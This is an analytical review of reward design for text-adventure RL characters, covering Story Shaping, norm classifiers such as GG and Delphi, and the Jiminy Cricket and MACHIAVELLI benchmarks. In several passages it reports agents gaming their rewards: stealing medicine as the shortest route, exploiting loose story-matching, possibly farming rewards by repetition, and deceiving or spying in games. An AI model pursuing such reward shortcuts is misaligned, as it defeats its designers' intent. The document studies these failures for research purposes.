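Intrinsic reward began as a way to make agents explore. Singh, Barto and Chentanez (2005), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, name Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on curiosity and earlier bonuses for exploration as the closest forerunners of their approach. They also drew on neuroscience research linking the brain chemical dopamine to novelty as well as to ordinary rewards. Psychologists already used the term "intrinsic motivation" for doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable.

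Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, argue that all rewards are internal, because an animal's own body generates its reward signals even when food or praise sets them off. They ask instead which rewards it would be good for an agent to have. A fitness function F gives a score to the agent's whole life history h, and the optimal reward function is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness once the agent has learned from it:

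r* = argmaxᵣ E[F(h)]

The expectation covers the different environments in which the agent might find itself. The agent learns only from r, and F judges the result.

Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps, using a simulated agent in a world of food and water like the one that Booth and colleagues later gave to their experts. The agent could not eat while it was thirsty. Its fitness rose by 1 for every step on which it was not hungry, and drinking added nothing directly. Some of the functions rewarded only what raised fitness, and all the functions that did better than the best of these had a penalty for thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a good deal, because some rewards made avoiding thirst so attractive that the agents did not eat often enough. Under the best reward function, a hungry agent lost 0.05 per step when it was thirsty and 0.01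 when it was not.

In a second experiment, food was inside boxes and escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps. The best reward function still favoured opening boxes, so the agent practised opening them before it could gain anything from it. This practice, which an observer might call play, meant the agent was ready when food appeared.

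These rewards included drinking and opening boxes because both eventually led to more food. Curiosity bonuses are also a means to a higher score, and most shrink as the agent becomes familiar with a place. Some do not shrink when they should. In the "noisy TV" problem, an agent neglects its task and keeps returning to a source of random events because it never learns to predict them. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a widely used curiosity bonus leads agents to seek out danger, a behavior researchers call "dancing with skulls".

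*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares ways to keep a curiosity bonus from changing the best policy. One existing method subtracts all the bonuses at the last step of each episode. Another reduces the bonus to zero before training ends. The paper's new method corrects the bonus whenever it would make the agent prefer an action that the score alone would not favour, or reject one that it would. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the new method did better than the uncorrected curiosity bonus, and none of the earlier methods did. The paper also shows that the potential form is sufficient but not necessary to protect the best policy.

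If they worked as intended, all of these methods would send the man in *9:05* to work unwashed. A style bonus rewards behavior the designer wants, so it has to keep its influence after training, and the designer accepts a lower score. Researchers can test an exploration bonus by checking whether the score rises, but a style bonus may be working well even when the score falls.

Singh and colleagues' definition can also cover style, since F may take any form and could score politeness. In their experiments, though, F was the number of steps on which the agent was fed. A character designer would have to write an F that measures politeness, which is the problem the extra reward was supposed to solve.

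### Changing the choice or the options

A designer can also use policy shaping, which leaves the reward unchanged and has an outside judge re-rank the available actions when the character chooses. After training on the score alone, the man's estimated value is 3.49 for leaving and 2.99 for showering and then leaving. If the judge adds 0.6 to the shower, its total becomes 3.59 and he heads for the bathroom. The judge has to track whether he has showered, or it will send him back again.

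Bahrpeyma separates methods like policy shaping from reward shaping because they leave the reward unchanged, so the theorems about reward shaping do not cover them. The agent gets no reward for approval, which removes one route to reward hacking but also means that the agent cannot plan for approval. If taking a shower gives a reward, training spreads the value of that reward back along the route to the bathroom, even if the route is long. Under policy shaping, the judge has to favour each step towards the bathroom. It also has to keep running while the game is played, because the man's own estimates still favour the front door. A big gain in the task will outweigh the judge's scores unless they are large enough.

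Action restriction removes options altogether. If the game deletes "steal" from the servant's commands, he will never use it, even during training, which neither a penalty nor a re-ranking can guarantee. However, the guarantee covers only the commands that the filter recognises, and the agent may find another command with the same effect. Restriction can also make a game impossible to win, for example if the only key belongs to someone else. The designer can bring about a courtesy only by blocking the alternatives. For example, if the front door stays locked until the man has showered, he showers once and leaves. This requires no bonus to tune, but the lock is a hand-written rule.

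Text-game agents already restrict actions for practical reasons. One of them, KG-A2C, filtered its commands using a knowledge graph, its stored set of facts about the world. Peng and colleagues built on KG-A2C, keeping the graph and also computing reward from it.

Constrained RL, which Roy and colleagues used for their arena character, leaves every command available but rules out policies that use some of them too often. With an ordinary reward, there is always a best policy that makes the same choice every time in a given state, but with limits on frequency, the best policy may have to choose at random. A servant who is allowed to steal on up to 1 percent of steps might walk past the same unguarded purse many times and then take it for no reason visible in the scene.

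## Can a story take the place of a reward function?

To reward a character directly for a decent morning routine, the designer has to think of every step and assign each one a reward value. People usually teach each other routines by describing how someone did them and trusting the listener to fill in the rest. Peng and colleagues based their method, Story Shaping, on this habit. The designer writes an exemplar story, a short account of how the task should go, and a program turns it into intrinsic reward.

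The story for *9:05* is one sentence in which the narrator wakes up, eats a Pop-Tart, takes a shower and starts work. It contains no numbers, game commands or directions to the kitchen.

### Sixty accounts of a bank robbery

Mark Riedl, one of the team, had tried an earlier version of the idea with Brent Harrison in *Towards Learning From Stories* (2016). They trained an agent in Pharmacy World, a small grid with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent has to bring home medicine, preferably the strong kind that needs a prescription. If it earns reward only for bringing home the strong medicine, it tends to steal the medicine, because stealing takes the fewest actions.

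The method uses a plot graph, a diagram of the events that can occur in stories about the errand. Some links in the graph put one event before another, so that the character withdraws money before going to the pharmacy. Others mark pairs of events that never occur in the same story. A program unrolls the graph into a tree in which each path is one acceptable story, and the agent's state includes its place in that tree. An action that leads to an event that comes next in the tree earns 10 points multiplied by the share of stories that contain the event. Every other action loses the agent 1 point. Recording the agent's place in the tree prevents the endless shower, because repeating an act such as entering a building does not advance the story.

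After 200,000 training episodes, the agent saw a doctor, withdrew money, bought the strong medicine and went home. When neither medical examination produced a prescription, it bought the weak medicine. Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl, in *Learning from Stories*, showed people replays of this agent next to one rewarded only for returning with medicine. In 108 comparisons, people judged the story-trained agent more humanlike 74 times, the other agent 20 times, and the two equal 14 times. But the researchers had written the acceptable stories themselves and matched the events to the game by hand.

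Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Learning From Stories*, a separate paper with the same main title, used 60 bank robbery stories written by crowdworkers. The learning program controlled all the characters: John the robber, Sally the teller and the police. When rewarded for ending the scene in any way, it had the police arrive at once and arrest John before he had taken anything. When rewarded for John leaving with the money, it had him open the cash register himself and walk out without dealing with Sally.

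To use the stories, a program had to match story events to the game's 97 actions. It compared their wording and accepted any pair whose similarity was above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, the robbery went much as it did when the researchers matched events by hand. At 0.8, the program found no match for anything the police did, so they never appeared. At 0.6, it matched events that had no real counterpart in the game, such as John seeing Sally, and John could complete many of the events by showing Sally his gun. Technically he was following an acceptable story, but Harrison and Riedl concede that most people would find his behaviour unnatural.

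### From a sentence to a reward

Story Shaping needs only one story and has no tree. It compares a knowledge graph from the story with one from the game. A knowledge graph is a set of facts stored as subject, relation, object triples. Peng and colleagues explain the process with the sentence "I drink coffee in the kitchen".

Before training, a language program labels the parts of the sentence by their roles, a technique called semantic role labelling. It identifies the narrator as the drinker, coffee as the thing drunk and the kitchen as the place. It then replaces the verb with a category from VerbAtlas, a resource that groups verbs by meaning. This produces two triples:

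- ⟨you, DRINK, coffee⟩
- ⟨you, in, kitchen⟩

Using the verb as a relation turns a past action into a lasting fact. The DRINK triple works like a stored "has showered" fact, but the designer doesn't have to add it to the game.

During play, the agent builds a second graph of its own world. In *9:05* and the two TextWorld games, a language model called ALBERT reads the game's text after each command and answers questions such as "Where am I?" and "What am I carrying?" The answers become new triples in this graph, which the agent also uses as its memory.

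At each step, the program counts how many newly added triples also appear in the story graph. If there are n of them, the agent receives

rˢ = n × ρ

where ρ is a fixed positive number. A second reward, rᵉ, encourages exploration by paying the agent for facts that it has never had in its graph before. The agent trains on the sum

r′ = r + αrˢ + βrᵉ

where r is the game's score and α and β set the weight of the two added rewards.

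Suppose the agent walks into the kitchen and then types "drink coffee". Entering the kitchen adds ⟨you, in, kitchen⟩, which matches the story and earns ρ. Drinking adds ⟨you, DRINK, coffee⟩ and earns ρ again. The kitchen triple earns nothing on the second step because it is no longer new. The reward is not subtracted later, as it would be under potential-based shaping, so the story can change which sequence of actions is best that morning.

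Peng and colleagues do not discuss what happens when a fact stops being true and then becomes true again. If the graph dropped the kitchen triple when the agent left and counted it as new when the agent returned, the agent could earn ρ by walking back and forth. Their agents did finish their games, so either this problem did not arise or the loophole was not worth exploiting at the weights they used.

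The story determines which facts earn a reward, but not how large the reward is. Suppose the man in *9:05* eats on his fifth command, showers on his tenth and reaches the office on his sixteenth. With a discount factor of 0.9 and 5 points for winning, eating and showering together add about 1.04αρ to the value of the longer morning. To make up for the 1.63 points lost to the delay, αρ must exceed about 1.56, nearly a third of the prize for winning. This calculation leaves out the exploration reward and any matching facts about places. The paper does not report the values of ρ, α or β. Every matching fact earns the same ρ, so being in the kitchen is worth as much as eating there.

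### Leaving out the order of events

Peng and colleagues deliberately left the order of events out of the story graph. A person who writes a story without knowing the game may put events in an order the game does not allow or include things it does not contain, and will skip steps such as walking from the bedroom to the kitchen. An agent that had to follow the story in sequence could get stuck at the first impossible event. With an unordered set of facts, the agent collects the ones it can reach and finds a workable order by trial and error.

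Dropping the order also keeps the learning problem smaller. Harrison and Riedl had to include the agent's position in the story tree in its state, and their tree for the robbery had 6,047 nodes at the loosest threshold.

The disadvantage is that some norms depend on the order of actions. A man who puts on clean clothes and then showers in them would collect the same story rewards as one who showers first, apart from a small difference due to discounting. The story reward will not prevent this, though the game may, or the designer can add a rule. In a shop, paying before taking the goods separates a customer from a thief, but knowing that a character did both does not show which came first.

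### What the agents did

For each of three games, *Shopping*, *See Doctor* and *9:05*, Peng and colleagues trained one agent with a story and one without. In *Shopping*, the character wins by getting clothes, and in the story the narrator finds a coupon and tries the clothes on before buying them. In *See Doctor*, the character wins by getting medicine, and the narrator drinks hot water, showers, sees a doctor and gets a prescription. Each trained agent then played its game 20 times and received 2 points on a commonsense score for each of these optional acts it performed. In *9:05*, the optional acts were eating the Pop-Tart and showering.

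| Game | Average steps, with and without story | Average commonsense score, with and without story | Games won, with and without story |
|---|---|---|---|
| *9:05* | 16.30 and 7.25 | 3.90 and 0.40 (of 4) | 100% and 100% |
| *Shopping* | 12.35 and 6.30 | 3.70 and 0.90 (of 4) | 100% and 100% |
| *See Doctor* | 19.15 and 14.30 | 6.70 and 0.70 (of 8) | 95% and 95% |

In *9:05*, these averages mean that the agent with the story performed 39 of the 40 possible acts over its 20 games, while the agent without it performed 4. The method changed the man's morning routine, and he still got to work in every game.

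But the commonsense score measures what the agent trained to do. The main text defines it as the total intrinsic reward in a test game, while an appendix describes a separate scoring mode with points for the acts in the story. Either way, a high score shows that the agent learned to collect its reward, not that it learned anything about mornings beyond that one sentence. For instance, changing out of muddy clothes earned no points because the story does not include it.

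The test games also had the same map and actions as the training games, so they could not show whether the man would wash in a different house. The paper describes only one trained agent for each condition, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between training runs. It also does not test the story and exploration rewards separately. The exploration reward alone is unlikely to explain a near-perfect score, but it may account for some of the extra steps.

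A designer would learn most from comparing the story with a hand-written bonus of the same size for eating and showering. An agent with that bonus would probably have behaved much the same. The story's advantage would then be the work it saves, which the experiments did not measure. In all three games, the optional acts only took extra time, so the results also do not show what an agent does when following the story would make it lose the game.

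### What the raters thought

Peng and colleagues also had people compare the agents, which provides evidence that does not depend on the reward. Thirty participants read pairs of transcripts, one from each agent, and chose the one that showed more common sense and knowledge of social norms. In *9:05*, 63.63 percent chose the agent with the story, 9.09 percent chose the other agent and the rest saw no difference. In *Shopping*, 66.67 percent chose the agent with the story and 8.33 percent chose the other. In *See Doctor*, 53.85 percent chose the agent with the story and 23.08 percent chose the other, but this difference was not statistically significant.

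These percentages come from very few people. The *9:05* figures fit a split of seven raters to one, with three undecided. The paper reports this result as significant at the 0.05 level, but an exact two-sided sign test gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the reported result probably relies on a one-sided test or an approximation. The direction was the same in all three games, which makes it more believable than a result from one game alone.

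The story did not clearly make the agent's behaviour easier to understand. Asked which transcript made the agent's reasons for acting clearer, 45.45 percent of raters of *9:05* chose the agent without the story and 36.36 percent chose the agent with it. In the other two games, the agent with the story had a small lead. Participants who preferred the agent without the story found its shorter path easier to follow. Peng and colleagues had hoped only that the longer routes would be no harder to understand, and the results are consistent with that.

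### Four characters on one map

The second experiment used LIGHT, the fantasy world with written personas. The researchers built a map with a town, an armoury, a dungeon and a meadow, and reaching the meadow won the game. They wrote stories for a thief, an adventurer, a thug and a bum. The thief takes gold bars from a manor and a small sack of gold from the sermon hall. The adventurer collects weapons and armour before taking treasure from the dungeon. The thug kills a watchmaker who cheated him, and the bum takes some donations from the town square on his way out.

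Another 29 participants were told which character to look for and read two transcripts, one from an agent trained on that character's story and one from an agent trained on a different character's story. They picked the right transcript 58.06 percent of the time for the thief, 62.50 percent for the adventurer, 64.71 percent for the bum and 72.73 percent for the thug. They picked the wrong one in 12 to 24 percent of cases, and otherwise could not tell. Every agent reached the meadow in every test game.

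This comparison is fairer than the first experiment's because both agents had a story and an exploration reward. Only the content of the story differed, and that changed the behaviour enough for people to notice. The percentages are consistent with between 17 and 33 answers per character, though many participants must have given several.

However, participants had some help from the survey instructions, which used a thief as an example and told them to choose actions such as stealing gold over fighting a dragon. The stories are also close to lists of things to do. The thug's story produces a scored reward for one act, hitting the watchmaker, and a reader who sees that act in a transcript can easily guess that the character is the thug. Peng and colleagues conclude that the agent can "comprehend exemplar quests", but an agent that had only learned to hit the watchmaker would have done just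 as well.

### Stories that do not fit the game

In January 2023, the researchers asked ChatGPT for the stories for the third experiment. They gave it the opening text of *9:05* and asked what the character would do before going to work. One answer included a cup of coffee, which the game does not contain, and another included exercise. For *Shopping*, ChatGPT suggested looking at the directory near the mall entrance, but this mall had none.

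The agents trained on these stories still finished every game. In one example, the shopping agent examined the clothes and tried them on before paying, while the agent without a story paid straight away. A new group of 34 participants judged the agent with the ChatGPT story to have more common sense, by 71.43 to 14.29 percent in *9:05* and 62.50 to 25 percent in *Shopping*.

The method has this tolerance because a fact that can never become true in the game never matches anything, so it neither adds to nor subtracts from the agent's score. The method is more vulnerable when the game contains the right object but the separate language tools that produce the story graph and the world graph describe it differently, because the agent is rewarded only for identical triples. Grouping verbs by meaning helps with "drink" and "sip", but the man would get no reward for eating toast if the story contained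 a Pop-Tart. Harrison and Riedl's similarity threshold would allow such near matches, but might also reward the wrong act.

The LIGHT results are weaker evidence that stories can come from someone unfamiliar with the game, because the researchers described the whole map to ChatGPT, including where every important object was. The adventurer trained on ChatGPT's story won by 83.33 to 16.67 percent, but the thief's lead was not significant. The paper also reports a result for a thug, although its appendix says the researchers left the thug out because ChatGPT would not write a violent story.

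They also asked ChatGPT to turn the LIGHT stories into triples. Its answer for the adventurer included ⟨sword, in, armory⟩, which gives the sword's location before the story begins. An agent with this triple as its target could earn the reward by finding out where the sword is, without picking it up. The appendix presents the exchange as a demonstration and does not make clear whether any agent trained on these triples.

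### What a story loses on the way

A follow-up paper, *A Mixture-of-Experts Approach to Few-Shot Task Transfer in Open-Ended Text Worlds* (2024), shows in more detail what happens to a character when a story becomes a list of rewards. Cui, Peng and Riedl wrote longer stories for a thief, an adventurer, a hunter and a hoarder, and printed the rewarded acts beside them.

The thief in the story values stealth and fights only when he has the advantage. He steals the donations in the sermon hall but keeps away from the priest because a knight is present. Later he kills a lone fisherman for a pearl, stabs a graveyard keeper in the back and digs up family heirlooms. The agent earns reward only for taking the dagger, the donations, the pearl and the heirlooms, and for hitting the fisherman and the graveyard keeper. Nothing in this list rewards stealth or discourages an attack on the priest in front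 of the knight. More strangely, the hoarder's list rewards the agent for hitting a bug, which the hoarder in the story steps on by accident.

Both problems arise because the method rewards only facts that become true. It can't reward a character for holding back, and it rewards accidental results the same way as intended ones. Cui and colleagues call their rewards both hand-crafted and generated from the stories, so a person may have edited the lists. Other researchers have handled prohibitions with classifiers of social norms, some of which were trained on children's comics.

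Cui and colleagues also note that Story Shaping trains a separate agent for each character. When they took an agent trained for one role and continued training it on a new one, it usually found few rewards beyond those it already knew. They addressed this by combining several trained agents and training another model to choose which one to follow. Thespian, another system by some of the same researchers, uses a single agent for several characters.

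### Later uses of the idea

The same matching reward can help an agent learn to win. In *Dialogue Shaping*, Zhou, Peng and Riedl (2023) had one copy of ChatGPT play an NPC who knew the game and another ask it questions, such as what the agent needed to kill a dragon. The second copy then turned the answers into a knowledge graph, which replaced the story graph. In the first of three LIGHT games, the agent learned the best route after about 10,000 training steps, compared with about 90,000 without the graph. Because the facts in the graph were necessary for winning, the experiment tested how fast the agent learned and not how it played.

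*Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning Towards Imparting Commonsense Knowledge* (Kubo, Uwano and Ohta, 2024) studies commonsense routines without using an exemplar story. It uses ScriptWorld, a set of text games built from many people's descriptions of everyday activities. A program groups the descriptions into a network of events, and the agent chooses each next step from two options. The agent loses 1 point for a wrong choice and earns 10 for finishing the activity.

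Kubo and colleagues added a one-time reward of 3 points for reaching the event with the most connections to others. In "taking a bath", this event was washing or taking a shower, and the agent got further with the reward than without it. In "baking a cake", it was waiting, and the reward made the agent do worse. The researchers suggest that the results differ because an agent can more easily finish without passing through the rewarded event in the cake activity. Six links in the cake network bypass the waiting, while only one in the bath network bypasses the shower. When they instead rewarded putting the cake in the oven, which only two links bypass, the agent did better. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on two activities and one random seed.

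The order of events matters in ScriptWorld, unlike in Story Shaping, because the wrong options are events from elsewhere in the network. ScriptWorld's agents learn what usually comes next in a routine, whereas the man in *9:05* had to learn acts that the game never required. Kubo and colleagues hoped that rewarding a shared event such as paying would help an agent apply what it had learned about buying a car to eating out, but they did not test this.

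No independent replication of Story Shaping seems to have appeared by late 2026. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) tested language-model agents that had no training on a story reward, varying both the agent's persona and the story around its task. For three kinds of action (reading, talking and testing), the story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in behaviour as the persona did. The patterns resembled stereotypes from the models' training text, such as consultations in medical settings and forensic tests in crime stories. More often than not, these habits made the agents worse at the task.

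## Can a model of social norms supply the reward?

An exemplar story rewards a few acts in one errand and can't discourage any others. A norm classifier estimates whether people would approve of an action described in a sentence, so a designer could apply it to any command that has a description in words, without writing a story for each game. It can also give low scores to actions the character should avoid.

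### Goofus and Gallant

*Goofus and Gallant* is an educational comic strip for children. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so every sentence about them is already labelled as proper or improper behaviour. In 2019, Spencer Frazier and colleagues used these sentences to train a classifier called GG. It correctly labelled up to 90 percent of sentences from the strip, and 83 and 85 percent of sentences from two other collections of text it had not trained on.

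Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, used GG to train game characters. For each sentence, GG produces a number L₊ for how strongly it reads as acceptable behaviour and another, L₋, for how strongly it reads as unacceptable. The first method, GG-pos, multiplies the game's reward by L₊:

R = R_game × L₊

GG-mix uses the difference between the two numbers, so a disapproved action can turn points into a penalty:

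R = R_game × (L₊ − L₋)

GG-shaped uses policy shaping. The agent's network gives each available action a raw score Lₐ, which determines how likely the agent is to choose it, and the classifier adjusts that score:

L′ₐ = Lₐ × (L₊ − L₋)

All three formulas multiply, whereas the intrinsic rewards described so far were added to the game's score. If the game gives no points for an act, multiplying by a high norm score still gives no points. In the third formula, raw scores can also be negative, and multiplying a negative score by a large positive number makes an approved action less likely.

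### A locker room, a bank robbery and a post office

The team built three small worlds in TextWorld. In Playground World, a child collects sports gear, puts it on, joins a team meeting and goes out to play. The child can also help teammates or interrupt them, but doesn't need to do either.

In Superhero World, the character has to find out about a bank robbery and stop it. He can do the informant a favour and persuade the robbers to surrender, or he can beat the informant and shoot the robbers. The violent route is shorter, so training on the score alone favours it.

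In Clerk World, a post office worker looks for ten forms and stamps them. Whenever the clerk helps or asks after a customer or coworker, one randomly chosen form stops being worth any points, so being kind directly reduces the points available to the clerk.

The classifier takes sentences as input, and their wording could bias its judgement, so the researchers hired 50 crowdworkers to describe the actions. They kept three descriptions of each action, and the game picked one at random every time the agent acted. The researchers trained each agent five times in each world.

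In Superhero World, the two reward-based agents, GG-pos and GG-mix, learned to take the peaceful route almost every time. The policy-shaped agent favoured it less consistently, and the agent trained on the score alone preferred violence. All four earned the maximum score.

In Clerk World, only the policy-shaped agent helped people much, and it earned about 40 percent of the best task score. GG-pos and GG-mix almost completely ignored the customers. Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that the norm reward was too small to make up for the lost forms. A simpler explanation, based on their formulas, is that helping a customer earns nothing from the game, so the norm score had nothing to multiply. In Superhero World, both ways of dealing with the informant or the robbers led to points, so the multiplier could make one way worth more than the other.

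This explanation fits Playground World less well. GG-pos and GG-shaped each spent about 40 percent of their actions there on behaviour that the researchers counted as normative, although it earned no points. But the count is doubtful, because the paper defines normative actions as everything that is neither on the shortest path to the goal nor a cause of failure, which, taken literally, includes annoying a teammate.

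The policy-shaped agent had trouble in Superhero World because GG misclassified some wordings of the action descriptions. The same action could therefore move up the ranking on one turn and down on another. This probably affects a reward-based agent less, because it learns from thousands of episodes, over which the differences between the three wordings average out.

### Misjudged actions

The paper lists GG's average scores for every action. These are some of them:

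| Action | Positive score | Negative score |
|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 |
| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 |
| Make fun of others | 0.324 | 0.202 |
| Ask informant | 0.333 | 0.294 |
| Beat informant | 0.266 | 0.290 |
| Prompt surrender | 0.309 | 0.294 |
| Shoot robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 |
| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 |

In Playground World, GG rated annoying teammates almost as highly as helping them. This was supposed to be the easy case, because a sports team getting ready for a game is close to the scenes in the comic. On average, GG also rated shooting the robbers above prompting them to surrender, and it rated walking south as worse than beating the informant.

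To test how much the wording mattered, the researchers trained GG-mix agents in Superhero World with the same rules and score, giving each agent one of three fixed sets of action descriptions. With two of the sets, the agent strongly preferred the peaceful actions. With the third, GG labelled some actions the opposite of what the researchers intended, and the agent learned a mixture of peaceful and violent behaviour. A studio that used such a classifier would have to recheck the classifier's behaviour whenever a writer reworded an action.

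### Twenty-five games with moral labels

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) tested norm models in much larger games. Its benchmark, Jiminy Cricket, consists of 25 text adventures from Infocom, the leading publisher of such games in the 1980s. Over six months, computer science students learned the language Infocom used to write the games, read more than 400,000 lines of source code and labelled every morally relevant event they found.

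A label records whether an event is good or bad, whether it affects the character or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Murder is a 3, theft a 2 and attempted theft a 1. An act with a bad aspect counts as bad even if the circumstances might justify it.

The games often reward bad behaviour. The researchers followed expert walkthroughs, which take a direct route to the full score, and found that 17.2 percent of the actions that earned points were immoral by their labels. One game rewards the player for killing a lizard gruesomely, while another gives no reward for helping an old man.

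The researchers wanted to keep the labels for testing, so their agent took its moral judgements from a separate classifier trained on short descriptions of everyday situations. They built the agent on CALM, an existing text-game player in which a language model proposes commands and Q-learning chooses among them. When the classifier's score for a command exceeded a threshold, the program subtracted 10 from the agent's estimate of that command's value, which in practice ruled the command out.

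The average harm to others, weighted by seriousness, fell from 3.13 per episode to 1.90, while progress through the games stayed almost the same, at 3.64 percent compared with 3.68. The paper reports the drop in harm as 64 percent, but its figures give 39 percent. Harm fell in all but three of the games. Two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, account for about half of the total reduction, so the effect in a typical game was smaller than the average.

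The classifier received only the command, phrased as a sentence beginning with "I", so it could not distinguish taking one's own coat from stealing a stranger's. Harm fell to 0.13 when the benchmark's labels replaced the classifier, so most of the remaining harm came from the classifier's mistakes.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried putting the judgement into the reward, with a penalty of 0.5 for each immoral action. This reduced harm to 2.15 with the classifier and 1.26 with the true labels. They conclude that reward shaping works less well than policy shaping. But they compared a penalty of 0.5 with a policy-shaping adjustment of 10, which amounted to a ban, and they report no other size of penalty. Too small a penalty would also explain the result. They point out that a reward has the advantage of taking account of what an action caused, whereas re-ranking requires judging the command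 before anything has happened.

### Fewer bad suggestions

*Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduces GALAD, an agent that does most of its moral learning before it plays. GALAD uses Delphi, a norm model trained on 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations. Given a description such as "killing a bear", Delphi estimates how likely people are to call it good, neutral or bad. The version GALAD uses has 11 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and running it at every step of training would have taken too much computing power.

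The researchers instead used Delphi to train a language model about a hundredth of its size, which suggests commands during play. The small model learned from nearly 700,000 examples of situations and commands in other text games. Each example counted towards its training in proportion to

1 − P(bad)

where P(bad) is Delphi's estimate that the command is bad in that situation. If Delphi put the chance at 0.9, the example had a tenth of the influence of a harmless one. The small model therefore learned to suggest fewer bad commands. The agent then trained on the game's score alone, choosing from these suggestions. GALAD works like a soft version of action restriction, and its reward contains no moral term.

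Ammanabrolu and colleagues report 25 percent less harmful behaviour and 4 percent better task performance than the best competing agents, though the two comparisons use different competitors. The 25 percent refers to harm divided by progress, which fell from 0.44 to 0.33. Harm itself fell from 1.48 to 1.26, or about 15 percent. The 4 percent is the relative increase in the share of a game completed, from 3.62 to 3.76 percent. Still, the harm result comes from five training runs at each of five starting points in all 25 games, far more than in most studies in this field.

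The team also tried adding a reward term to GALAD that subtracted points according to how unacceptable a smaller version of Delphi rated an action. Harm rose to 1.53 and progress fell to 2.45 percent. Policy shaping with the same small model did better, with harm at 1.33 and progress at 3.54 percent. Plain GALAD still did better than both, and it trained up to five times faster than the policy-shaped version.

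Ammanabrolu and colleagues argue that both techniques force the agent to pursue two goals at once while its training is still noisy. That may be right, but they again list only one weight for the reward, 10. In Jiminy Cricket, a penalty of 0.5 left progress unchanged and allowed a good deal of harm, while the larger penalty in GALAD came with a sharp loss of progress. The classifiers differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but the pattern resembles the balancing problem that Roy and colleagues had with lava and markers. Nobody in these studies searched for a good weight or let constrained RL find one, so the case against a norm reward is weaker than either paper suggests.

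### Do people agree with the labels?

Before using Jiminy Cricket's labels to judge agents, Ammanabrolu and colleagues checked them against other people's opinions. Five crowdworkers saw each of 210 randomly chosen labelled moments, along with the 15 turns before it. The workers considered 81 percent of the moments morally relevant. They agreed with the benchmark on whether the act was good or bad 67 percent of the time. Agreement fell to 50 percent when whom the act affected also had to match, and to only 24 percent for the full label, which includes seriousness.

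Part of the gap arises because the two groups answered different questions. The students judged each act by itself, while the workers had seen what led up to it. In the original data, break-ins are labeled bad whatever the reason.

But the workers also disagreed with each other. Pairs of workers agreed on good or bad 83 percent of the time, with partly overlapping answers counted as agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.30, where 1 means perfect agreement. On the full label, pairs agreed 35 percent of the time and alpha was 0.17.

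People agreed least about how serious each act was, which is a particular problem for a reward function. To list forbidden acts, a designer only needs to know which acts are bad. A reward must also give each act a number, because the agent uses those numbers to trade a lie against a theft, and both against game score. Ammanabrolu and colleagues dealt with this by leaving seriousness out of their main results, so one rude remark counted as much as one murder. (They report that including it did not change the overall pattern.) This may be acceptable for comparing agents, but a character trained on such a reward would have no reason to prefer rudeness to murder.

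No single norm reward can therefore match everyone's judgement. Even a classifier that reproduced the benchmark's good-or-bad labels perfectly would conflict with about a third of the workers' judgements. A studio could reduce this problem by rewarding only the norms on which its players largely agree and leaving disputed cases to its writers.

Someone also has to decide which group's norms to use. *Goofus and Gallant* teaches children in Western society what adults considered good manners when the comic appeared, and Al Nahian and colleagues warn that some of those manners may no longer be normal. Ammanabrolu and colleagues acknowledge that the games, the labels and the data behind Delphi all lean heavily towards Western norms. Of their 71 workers, 70 percent were white and 66 percent described themselves as liberal or moderately liberal.

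A game character may need different norms from the players' own. A town in a fantasy world can have its own customs about guests, debts or duels, and a character from that town should follow them. Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that a designer could train a new classifier on text from the right society, but add that suitable collections of text are uncommon. For an invented society, the studio would have to write the collection itself.

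### MACHIAVELLI and newer scores

In 2023, Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games in which the player chooses from a list of actions instead of typing commands. Its labels cover 13 kinds of violation, such as deception, stealing and spying, as well as harm to other characters' well-being and attempts to gain power. Separate categories are useful to a designer who wants, for example, a guard who never steals but sometimes lies.

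Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, used these categories to change an agent's behaviour after training. They first trained an agent on the score of each game. They then trained a separate classifier for each kind of violation and mixed its judgement with the agent's own choice:

π(a) = (1 − α) P_agent(a) + α P_norm(a)

P_agent is the probability that the agent would choose action a. P_norm, a probability based on the classifier, is higher for actions that avoid the violation. Suppose that for lying, P_agent is 0.9 and P_norm is 0.2. The agent then lies with probability 0.55 when α is 0.5, and with probability 0.34 when α is 0.8. A designer can adjust α without retraining anything.

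The paper compares this method with the artificial conscience from the 2023 work, which lowers the value of harmful actions during training. The results come from ten games. Scores are percentages of the points available, and violations are counted relative to an agent that chooses actions at random.

| Agent | Points | All violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained on score only | 29.7 | 162 |
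| Conscience during training | 27.7 | 106 |
| Adjusted after training, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
| Adjusted after training, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 |

Mujtaba and colleagues emphasise that their method produced fewer violations, but at α = 0.5 it removed only slightly more than the conscience did, and it lowered the agent's score by fourteen points instead of two. At α = 1, the agent scored no better than random choice. The new method looks better on the violation it targets. When the researchers aimed it at deception with α at 0.5, the deception score was 79, compared with 98 for the conscience. Its main attraction for a designer is separate control over each kind of behaviour.

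But the separate controls affect one another. Agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, so a designer who discourages only killing may get a character that lies more. Mujtaba and colleagues think this tradeoff reflects how the games are written, since a scene often offers a lie as the alternative to violence.

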